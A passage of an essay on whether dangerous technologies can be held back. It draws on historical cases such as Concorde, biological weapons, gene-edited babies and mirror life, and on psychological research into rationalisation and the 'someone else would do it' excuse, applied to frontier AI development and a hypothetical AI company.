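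American airlines never bought a Concorde. Air & Space Magazine's *When Concorde Begins Service, Passengers Went Transatlantic in a Jiffy* reports that airlines initially ordered more than 100, but the manufacturers built only 20, including prototypes and test aircraft. British Airways and Air France started with seven each. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Beggs correctly predicted that other countries would build supersonic airliners, but he greatly overestimated what America would lose by not building one.

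Two later events helped make his forecast wrong. Oil became much more expensive in 1973, which hurt an aircraft that burned so much fuel. That year the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over its land, so Concorde could not fly at full speed between American cities. The ban made the foreign aircraft less valuable as well as the American one. A government that controls a large market can therefore weaken its rivals' reasons to build a technology, even if it can't order them to stop.

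Congress gave up little by cancelling an aircraft that would probably have lost money, so the cancellation is weak evidence that a country would forgo a profitable technology. It is much better evidence against trusting officials who say that a country must build something because its rivals will. The case also gives reason to be wary of promises to stop. Kennedy listed reasons for stopping the project, but the executive agencies that ran it kept finding grounds to continue, and it took a vote in Congress to end it.

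The halt may turn out to be a long delay. On 30 June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing the 1973 ban with a noise standard (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes a test aircraft from the company Boom as the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier. Even if an American company succeeds, the first American-built supersonic airliner will enter service more than half a century after officials called such aircraft the next step.

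### Biological weapons

The United States spent more than 25 years developing weapons that spread diseases such as anthrax. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced these weapons, without waiting for a treaty, and limited American research to defence. His advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable weapons, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who urged the government to give up biological weapons, also warned that American research could show poorer countries a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

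The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and signed it. At about the same time, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. By the 1980s the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

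In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and scientists disagreed about the evidence. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

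This is probably the best historical evidence for the replacement claim. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty promising to do the same but then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to America, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. The treaty gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying, so a country that kept its promise could not reassure its rival.

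But the Soviet programme began decades before 1969 and would probably have expanded whatever Nixon did, because Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering would make better weapons. If the United States had continued, the world would probably have had two large programmes instead of one, with twice as many chances of an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. The replacement claim was right about what the Soviet Union would do, but it would have been a poor reason for America to keep making the weapons.

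America could also risk being cheated because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A government that gave up advanced AI might have no such protection if a rival secretly built a system that could overpower its defences. For AI, then, the main lesson of the convention is that an agreement without inspection protects a country little better than unilateral restraint.

Nearly every country has joined the convention, no government openly defends having biological weapons, and most countries that could make them appear not to. Iraq and South Africa had secret programmes in the 1980s and later ended them, and the American government believes that Russia and North Korea still have such programmes. That is a poor record if one programme could destroy humanity, but a fairly good one if the danger grows with the number of countries that have the weapons.

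### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many people expected someone to clone a human being soon. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, although the United States never passed a federal law against it and a 2005 United Nations declaration opposing it was not binding. Nearly thirty years after the Dolly announcement, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

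The science advanced in that time. Companies now clone pets and horses, and in 2018 Chinese researchers reported cloning two monkeys by the same basic method. They implanted 79 embryos to get those two healthy infants. A clinic that tried this with people could expect many miscarriages and probably some badly ill children. It would also have few customers, since most people who want a child of their own can use safer methods. Human cloning therefore shows that a ban can last when few people would gain much by breaking it.

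Editing the genes of an embryo is more tempting, because it might prevent an inherited disease in a child and all of that child's descendants. It also became much easier after 2012, when scientists turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

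In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene so that they could not catch HIV from their father or anyone else. Doctors already had a reliable way to prevent a father from infecting his child at conception, so the girls gained little. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and may not have reached every cell. A third edited child was born the following year.

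He Jiankui needed only a laboratory, a fertility clinic and a few willing colleagues, with no rare material or huge budget. Several American scientists knew something of his plans and did not stop him. Because no one was watching the clinics, a norm among scientists was not enough to stop one determined person.

The aftermath is less favourable to the view that the first breach ends all restraint. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to produce edited babies too, but the health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. Nobody has announced the birth of another edited baby in the eight years since the experiment, though we would expect one if rivals had been waiting to follow.

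Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic engineering, although it might make them more competitive, and that they reached this position without an explicit agreement. But any advantage would take a generation to appear, and parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos. The restraint may also be weakening. In 2025 investors including Sam Altman put about $30 million into Preventive, a start-up that studies whether embryos can be edited safely. If it finds a safe method, the main argument against edited babies will be much weaker, and we will learn how much of the restraint was due to ethics rather than danger.

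### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. Chemists can make mirror images of these molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In principle, scientists could eventually assemble an entire bacterium from mirror-image parts.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while their defences barely responded. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through the environment with little to stop it. The group thought building one was at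 least ten years away and would take a large investment. They recommended that scientists not create mirror organisms, and that funders not pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe.

The group included people who had wanted to build such cells, among them Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one but gave up the project after considering the danger. A builder's warning is more persuasive than an outsider's because the builder understands the technology and loses something by giving it up. When a builder quits, there is also one fewer person to do the work.

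Scientists, funders and officials met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the warning, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. Disagreement has since centred on how early research should stop. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argues that mirror organisms are so far off that restricting research on mirror molecules would sacrifice useful work for little benefit.

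Restraint over mirror life has required very little sacrifice so far, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium and no company depends on selling one. It has also lasted only two years. The proper test will come when somebody can make most of the parts and has a commercial reason to make the rest. Still, the scientists acted at a favourable moment. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading, because the designs, skills and customers for a new invention do not exist yet.

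In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, including the use of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The pause lasted less than a year, and biologists were more willing to accept it because they could expect to resume their experiments. The rules became looser as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

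### The problem of counting

We can't work out how often restraint succeeds from a list of restrained technologies, because we also need to know how many technologies people tried to stop. Thirty successes would be impressive out of forty attempts, but not out of three thousand.

Maas thinks we probably underestimate how often technologies have been stopped or slowed. People remember weapons that armies used better than weapons that nobody built. Few know, for example, that Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. If Congress had kept funding the supersonic airliner until it flew, historians might now describe it as inevitable.

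But the same lists can exaggerate how often technologies have been held back. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine. A simpler explanation is that batteries were heavy and held little energy, and electric cars returned once batteries improved. Maas accepts that cost or technical doubt explains some of his cases and that the reasons are often hard to establish. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than ten further candidates that its researchers have not investigated. These include nanotechnology and airships, though airships may simply have been worse than aeroplanes.

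Nuclear weapons are one of the few technologies for which we can count the attempts as well as the successes. Maas estimates that governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built some and dismantled them, so roughly 70 per cent of the programmes ended without a bomb. In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Many of the countries that stopped had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and others stopped under heavy pressure, but these are still cases of restraint.

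Whether 70 per cent is enough depends on the danger. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the number of machines, so stopping half the nuclear power stations roughly halved the nuclear waste. If a single AI system could threaten the world, preventing most such systems would not be enough.

### How AI compares

The cases differ in several features that plausibly affected the outcome.

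| | Supersonic airliner | Biological weapons | Cloning and edited babies | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first user | Doubtful | Low for a nuclear power | Low so far | Low | Very high |
| Capable actors | Three | Dozens of countries | Many clinics | None yet | Five or six, with others months behind |
| Visibility | High | Low | Low before a birth | Fairly low | High for data centres, low for research |
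| Cost | Billions of dollars | Moderate | Low | High | Billions of dollars |
| Supply bottleneck | A few aircraft makers | Little | Little | Mirror-image cell parts | Advanced chips |
| Did builders ask for restraint? | No | Some biologists did | Yes, for editing | Yes | Yes, while continuing to build |

AI seems to differ most from the technologies that were stopped or slowed in its value to the first user. Frontier developers already have large revenues, and each new model can earn money long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Maas observes that projects were easier to abandon when they had a long, uncertain path with nothing to sell along the way, when the public was averse to them, and when a single institution controlled them. He considers all of these features weaker or absent in AI.

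On the other side, Grace argues that a technology's value depends on what it does to its owner. If a superintelligence would probably kill the people who built it, it is worth no more to them than a machine nobody wants. Governments would then need good information more than self-denial. This argument works only if leaders believe the danger is high. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 5 per cent and the chance of enormous wealth at 50 per cent will still be tempted to build it.

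The number of capable actors matters because every one of them has to hold back. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back for ten years, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent for five actors and 8 per cent for fifty. On this measure, frontier AI is easier to stop than gene editing, which almost any good fertility clinic could attempt. In practice, the choices are not independent. One law can bind several companies, and Grace notes that countries with different cultures have often adopted similar rules. But one breach can also lead to others if rivals respond by racing.

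People disagree about what happens when one country holds back. In the comments on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that a pause by the United States alone would let China close the gap, leaving both countries less time for safety when it mattered most. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might relax if it faced less competition, or might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman thought that copying would reduce the effect but not reverse it. America's withdrawal from supersonic airliners did not lead to a foreign triumph, which fits Larks's view better, but the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme when it had no American one to compete with, which fits Shulman's.

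The strongest reason to think AI could be stopped or slowed is that it depends on scarce, visible hardware. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes the largest projects fairly easy to see. They see controlling those chips as a way to enforce a worldwide halt. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city would be much harder to hide than a weapons programme, which Soviet scientists could conceal inside apparently ordinary laboratories.

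Korzekwa notes that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but a data centre that trains an AI model may look just like one that updates a search engine. Barnett and Scher also warn that training may not always need so many chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The cost of AI is therefore a much bigger obstacle to building the most advanced models than to building models that were the most advanced two years ago. A limit on AI capability would need stricter enforcement each year, unlike a ban on supersonic flight over land, which needs no more enforcement now than in 1973.

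Norms might fill part of the gap, but they can be fragile. The taboo on research into cooling the planet weakened in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a leading atmospheric chemist, published a paper on the subject. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold two years later. He doubts that a taboo would work as well for AI, because so many people already have careers in it. He expects more from a norm against breaking AI safety rules, like the one that would end the career of an executive who built an illegal reactor, but the rules would have to exist first.

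AI most resembles mirror life in that the people building it asked for restraint. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and the company heads who supported a slowdown in September know the technology as well as Adamala knows synthetic cells. But Adamala stopped, while the AI companies have kept training more capable models, with delays of weeks. The main difference is that the mirror-life scientists spoke out when the technology was at least ten years away and no company's survival depended on it. AI was at a similar stage in 2015, when Altman dismissed the chance of stopping it and proposed a new laboratory.

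## Why do people come to accept what they think will happen anyway?

Scientists asked for restraint over mirror life because they thought restraint could work. People who are sure that a technology will arrive have less reason to ask for restraint, and expecting the technology may also make them more comfortable with it. Psychologists and economists have studied two ways this could happen.

An engineer at Marlow may think that models like Marlow's are coming whatever anyone does. She may then begin to see them as safer or more useful, although she has learned nothing new about them. This is rationalisation, or judging something more favourably because one expects it or has already chosen it. Alternatively, she may still think the models will be a disaster but feel that her own work on them does no harm, since a competitor's engineers would otherwise do it. This is the replacement excuse,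 which changes her view of her own part in the outcome but not her view of the outcome itself.

### Warming to the likely winner

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people rationalise an outcome before it happens. They surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. Each participant read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record, which ranged from an eight-point victory for Al Gore to an eight-point victory for George W. Bush. Participants then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's victory would be.

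Republicans rated Bush lower when his victory seemed less likely, and Democrats did the same with Gore. Kay and colleagues call this "sour grapes", after Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes she cannot reach are sour. They also looked for "sweet lemons", meaning that people warm to an unwelcome outcome as it becomes more likely. Republicans warmed to Gore in this way, but Democrats warmed to Bush so slightly that it could have been chance. The forecast made no clear difference to how people who supported neither party rated the candidates, perhaps because they cared less about who won.

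The forecast changed opinions only modestly. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests it explains about 6 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with nearly 40 per cent for their party.

An election forecast also shows what other voters think, so some participants may simply have copied other voters. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Some students read about a very large change and others about a small one, and the change could be a rise or a cut. Students rated a large change more favourably when it was more likely, whether it was a rise or a cut, though they always preferred cuts to rises. The probability of a small change did not affect how they rated it.

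### Just before and just after

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, looked for rationalisation outside the laboratory in three studies, reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). She compared people's attitudes just before and just after a change took effect.

One study concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements and surveyed some on the Tuesday before the ban and others on the Tuesday after. The second group thought the ban less inconvenient and less of an infringement on people's rights. But the two groups were made up of different people and may have differed in other ways.

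In Ontario, Laurin asked 248 smokers how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to ban it. Smokers who answered a second survey just before the law took effect gave much the same figures as before, while those who answered just afterwards gave lower ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018). Laurin interprets this as smokers playing down how much the law would affect them, though they may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal.

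The third study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 621 Americans in December 2016, in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and in the days after it. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that participants were nearly twice as likely to express more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it. The pattern also appeared among people who had wanted another president and people who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony, and it did not depend on whether participants had learned anything that changed their opinion of him. Laurin had published the plan for this study in advance, so she could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. However, new presidents often enjoy a brief rise in popularity, which may reflect goodwill as well as rationalisation.

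Laurin concluded that polls taken before a change overestimate how much opposition will remain once it happens. The association's article applied this to New York's plan to charge drivers for entering central Manhattan. The charge began in January 2025. Support rose within months, but traffic also moved faster, which gave drivers a good reason to change their minds. Laurin's studies are better evidence of rationalisation because they covered a few days, which gave people little time to find out whether the change was working.

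### Certain rules and uncertain ones

People don't always come to accept what they expect. Psychologists have also found "reactance", in which people value a freedom more because someone is trying to take it away. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and react against it when it might not happen.

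Researchers told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who had read only the experts' view, frequent drivers liked the lower limits more when the law was certain and less when it was merely likely. Both effects were moderate (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

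Laurin and colleagues told 258 Americans about a ban on using phones while driving, set either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain to take effect, phone use seemed less important to those who read about an American ban than to those who read about an Indian one. When the American ban was uncertain, phone use seemed more important, even if the chance of officials rejecting the ban was quite small. Both versions gave the same information about the ban's popularity, so the difference seems to come from having to live under the ban, rather than from taking its certainty as a sign that nobody objected and that it was therefore a good law.

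These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, in which students came to accept a large rise that was only 80 per cent likely. Perhaps people react more strongly to the prospect of giving up something they do, like driving fast, than to the prospect of losing money, but neither set of experiments tested this.

If certainty matters this much, people who dislike AI might accept it when told it is inevitable but fight it when told it is very likely. AI companies may react to safety laws in a similar way. People react against restrictions that might not happen, so some of the industry's hostility to a bill could fade once it is certain to become law. The companies' financial reasons for opposing it would remain.

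Laurin and colleagues suggested that citizens will put up with a government that seems permanent but turn against it once they see similar governments fall. The same kind of shift may have helped calls for slower AI development spread so quickly in September 2026, after leading developers started to treat a slowdown as possible. But people also had new reasons for concern by then.

Acceptance depends on attention as well as certainty. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people also accepted restrictions when nobody drew their attention to the restrictive part, or when they were too mentally occupied to think about it.

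### How reliable is the research?

Earlier tests for rationalisation had mixed results. According to Kay and colleagues, a 1982 experiment found that people liked a lottery prize more when they thought they had a good chance of winning it, but only if the prize was large. In 1991 two psychologists asked students about events such as a steep rise in the price of sports tickets and found no rationalisation. Kay and colleagues think the students did not care enough about the tickets. This may be right, but the theory becomes hard to disprove if researchers can explain every failure this way. The tuition experiment partly answers this objection because it deliberately varied the size of the change.

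The speed-limit experiment is weaker evidence because each group had only about 25 students and several results were close to the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Large effects in small experiments can vanish when the experiments are repeated with more people. That happened to another of Kay's findings, that reading about order in nature makes people keener to pursue their goals. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an original effect of 0.49 standard deviations and an effect of −0.02 in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments. The failed replication tested a different claim, so it does not refute rationalisation, but it is a reason to distrust the size of effects found in small samples. Laurin's later studies used larger samples and real events, and they make the direction of the effect more believable than any estimate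 of its strength.

### AI became normal and less popular

People do not always warm to whatever becomes part of their lives. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after chatbots such as ChatGPT became widespread. The surveys covered seven uses of AI, including hiring and decisions to release prisoners. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24 to 30 per cent, and average acceptance fell for five of the seven uses.

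American polls from 2026 show a similar trend. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31 to 27 per cent in a year, but was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

This does not contradict Laurin's findings about the days around a change, because people who have used AI for years have had time to discover real faults. They may also think that AI in general is unavoidable but that they can still prevent a particular use, such as letting it decide who leaves prison. In that case we would expect some of them to react against that use.

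People can also adapt to something without approving of it. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 per cent felt that people need to keep up with it. At least 42 per cent must have agreed with both. In an earlier TIME report, the pollster Daniel Colson said voters did not see stopping AI as an option but also thought it risky to give the industry free rein. Most wanted development to continue with safeguards. People who believe that nobody can stop AI can therefore still want to regulate it, though the belief may make them less willing to consider a halt.

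Experiments would be better evidence than polls, but the closest ones tested something slightly different. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive on different dates between 2026 and 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Menon and Zhang varied when AI would arrive, not whether anyone could prevent it, and people's views on safety nets do not reliably predict whether they would support a pause.

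Researchers in Munich and Vienna asked 1,202 people in Britain to imagine a future in which AI either destroyed more jobs than it created or created more than it destroyed. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports that those who imagined job losses trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. A separate experiment with 1,200 Americans gave the same result. One of the researchers, Armin Granulo, recommended telling people that AI's course is not predetermined and that voters can shape it. The advice is sensible, but the experiments compared a bad future with a good one and did not test whether people thought either was avoidable.

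Researchers could test this directly by telling some people that nobody can stop AI and others that governments could, while giving both groups the same account of its dangers and the same likely date. They could then ask each group how dangerous it thought AI was and whether it would support a law to slow it down. If people who thought AI was unstoppable judged it less dangerous, they would be rationalising. If they judged it equally dangerous but opposed the law, they might just think the law would not work.

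### Eight people and eight mice

People can use the replacement excuse without changing their opinion of the outcome. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money to agree to the killing of real mice. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight of the group's mice died if even one member chose killing. Participants were significantly more likely to agree to the killing in groups. *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, an earlier paper by Falk and Szech on this design, reported that the choice to kill varied steadily with how much people believed the result depended on them.

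The members of these groups had good reason to doubt that refusing would help. In a 2013 experiment, about 46 per cent of people deciding alone accepted €10 for the death of a mouse. If each member of a group were equally willing, the chance that the other seven would all refuse would be 0.54 to the power of seven, or about 1.3 per cent, so a member who refused would almost certainly save no mice. But the chance that at least one of the eight would take the money would be more than 99 per cent, so nearly all the mice would die, whereas people deciding alone would have spared more than half of them.

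The excuse would be accurate for each member largely because one person's choice was enough to kill the mice. If all eight had needed to agree, equally willing people would have killed the mice in only about 0.2 per cent of groups. AI companies are in a similar position to the group members when any one company can release a dangerous model without the others' consent.

Other evidence for the excuse turned out to be weaker than it looked. In 2013, Falk and Szech also let people trade over the lives of mice in a market, where about 76 per cent accepted a death for €10 or less, a higher share than among people deciding alone. One possible reason was that a seller who refused could expect someone else to make the deal. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found the same difference but traced it to repetition, since people in the market had traded several times and those deciding alone had chosen once.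 When both groups decided repeatedly, the difference disappeared. The groups of eight did not trade over several rounds, so this objection does not apply to them.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the replacement excuse more directly. Participants could take a selfish action for profit, and in some situations another participant could take it if they refused. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports that people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else might do so, but only if no social norm classified the action as immoral. In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir more cautiously call their data consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. This caution is appropriate because an experiment can fail to detect a small difference.

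Many people would say it is wrong to kill a mouse for money, yet Falk and colleagues found that people were still more willing to do it in a group. Perhaps a norm has to be widely shared to block the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, and this one may not have been, since nearly half the people deciding alone in 2013 took the money. If so, the excuse should sway AI engineers, who disagree about whether building frontier models is wrong, more than fertility doctors asked to implant an edited embryo.

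### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The excuse helped him live with his part in the work, but he was not rationalising the outcome, which he warned might be terrible.

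Hinton's excuse may well be true, even if he finds it consoling. Several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the method of training neural networks that he helped make famous. Without him, they might have developed it more slowly or persuaded fewer people to use it, but AI would probably still have reached something like its present state, perhaps some years later.

The replacement excuse also fits many heads of AI companies better than rationalisation does. If they had come to like advanced AI merely because they expected it, they would be unlikely to warn that it could kill everyone. Expecting it may still have led them to think it somewhat less dangerous than they otherwise would, which is harder to detect.

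We also can't use experiments on students and voters to explain an executive's views. Kay and colleagues studied outcomes that their participants could not control, whereas a frontier developer can affect when AI arrives and how safe it is. The developer also knows far more about its rivals and has far more money at stake. If many of a company's employees think AI is inevitable, working there may have changed their minds, or people who already thought so may have been more likely to apply.

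The order of events can sometimes help show whether a belief is a rationalisation. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) describes a common form in which a person acts, then invents beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often comes to hold them. Altman made the inevitability claim before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it to defend his own laboratory, but he may already have wanted to start one. People who want something often overestimate its chances, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish this from rationalisation. In the 1980 American election, for instance, voters' expectations and preferences correlated at 0.51, which could mean that they favoured the likely winner or that they expected their favourite to win.

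Legislators may find the belief convenient too. Leach argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that assuming inevitability makes legislating easier in many ways. A senator who thinks AI is coming regardless only has to decide how to manage it and can avoid the harder question of whether to allow it.

### Critics can rationalise as well

People who oppose AI development also have beliefs that suit them. An employee who resigns in protest would like to think leaving made a difference, and a campaigner who has spent ten years arguing for a pause has a motive to believe governments could enforce one. Someone who has decided not to campaign may find comfort in thinking disaster is certain.

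*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic stories among critics as well as enthusiasts. It describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, as fatalistic for warning that AI is on course for catastrophe, and the investor Marc Andreessen as equally deterministic about markets and progress. The comparison is unfair to the institute in one respect, because the institute thinks governments could still prevent the catastrophe by acting together, and so does not consider it inevitable.

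A belief can be comforting and still be true. *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation* argues that before calling a belief biased, we need a clear standard for what an unbiased person would believe and evidence that people systematically depart from it. The experiments on elections and tuition fees meet this requirement fairly well, since a forecast about who will win is no evidence of who would govern better. We seldom have such a standard for AI, because experts disagree about how soon rivals would replace a developer that stopped.

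Someone's motives affect how much we can learn from their word. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a rival would replace Marlow's model within a month. Marlow's chief executive would say so 95 per cent of the time if it were true, and 80 per cent of the time if it were false, because she had convinced herself. Hearing her say it should still raise our estimate, but only from 50 to about 54 per cent. We would learn much more from the rival's release schedule.

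### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

A useful test is whether people say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Marlow's chief executive could promise to withdraw the model if no competitor releases a similar one within three months. If three months pass and she says only that the competitor must be running late, her claim no longer depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead passes this test better than a general statement that AI is coming.

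Another way to test an objection is to change the proposal and see whether the objection changes. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes an agreement for America and China to both pause. The opponent replies that America can't pause alone, and repeats this after the supporter explains that both countries would pause. Real opponents often have better objections, such as the difficulty of detecting cheating. But anyone who gives the same reply to a joint pause as to a unilateral one has not considered the difference between them.

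Companies could also guard against rationalisation by changing the order of their questions. In the election experiment, people read who was likely to win before they rated the candidates. Marlow could ask its safety staff to write down how dangerous a model is before anyone tells them how close the competitor is to releasing one. The directors might still release the model after hearing about the competitor, but they would have an estimate of the danger that the news had not influenced.

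## If someone else would do it, is it permissible to do it?

Suppose Marlow's chief executive is not rationalising. She has seen the competitor's release schedule and knows that if Marlow withholds its model, the competitor will release an equally dangerous one next month. Criminals will break into hospital computers either way, but she still has to decide whether it is permissible for Marlow to help them. Members of the British Parliament faced the same moral question when they debated the slave trade in 1792.

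### What Pitt told the Commons

On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, proposed that the House of Commons abolish it. William Pitt, the prime minister, spoke in support. Pitt thought people were greatly influenced by an objection they seldom stated openly, that Britain's withdrawal would do little good because other nations would carry on the trade. He mimicked the people who made this objection, who called themselves friends to humanity but said Britain should wait because "the French will not abolish,--the Dutch will not abolish".

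Pitt disputed the claim that other countries would take up Britain's share of the slave trade. He said France was unlikely to because of the situation in Saint-Domingue, which was then in the middle of a slave revolt. That colony had taken three quarters of the slaves France's colonies required. He added that other countries would need up to £2 million to buy the 30,000 or 40,000 people involved. Denmark had already decided to stop, and Southey's *1792* reprints an edict of 16 March in which the Danish king announced the abolition of his subjects' slave trade.

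Pitt also said that if the trade was a crime, Britain should give it up even if every other country continued. He asked how the trade could ever end if each nation waited for all the others. He warned that other nations could cite the example of Britain, which had investigated the trade thoroughly and still allowed it. Britain would then have to "answer for their crimes, as well as our own".

The warning about Britain's example is partly another dispute about facts, because it assumes that what Britain did would influence other countries. Someone who is certain they would ignore Britain can set the warning aside. Pitt's statement that a crime remains a crime does not depend on what anyone else does, so it is the part of his speech that still applies if we grant the replacement claim.

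Henry Dundas, the home secretary, weakened the motion against the slave trade by inserting the word "gradually" (Mullen, 2021, *Henry Dundas*). The Commons passed the amended motion by 230 to 85, and Britain did not ban the trade until 1807.

Other traders then replaced much of Britain's slave trade. The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database estimates that ships took about 80,000 people a year from Africa between 1776 and 1800, and still took about 71,000 a year between 1826 and 1850, mostly to Brazil and Cuba. Pitt had overestimated how hard it would be for other traders to find the money. According to an account of Thomas Clarkson's later work in *The History of the Rise*, his history of the campaign, British abolitionists turned to the West Indies partly because they had less power over foreign slave traders.

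However, Brazilian and Cuban planters would probably have bought more slaves even if Britain had stayed in the trade. Britain also used treaties and its navy against foreign slave ships, which it could hardly have done while its own merchants were trading. Brazil suppressed the trade in 1850, after British warships had seized slave ships in its harbours. So the replacement claim was largely right about the first few decades, but it left out what Britain could do about other traders once British merchants had stopped. Hardly anyone today thinks the Brazilian trade shows that those merchants were entitled to continue.

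### Beans and bandits

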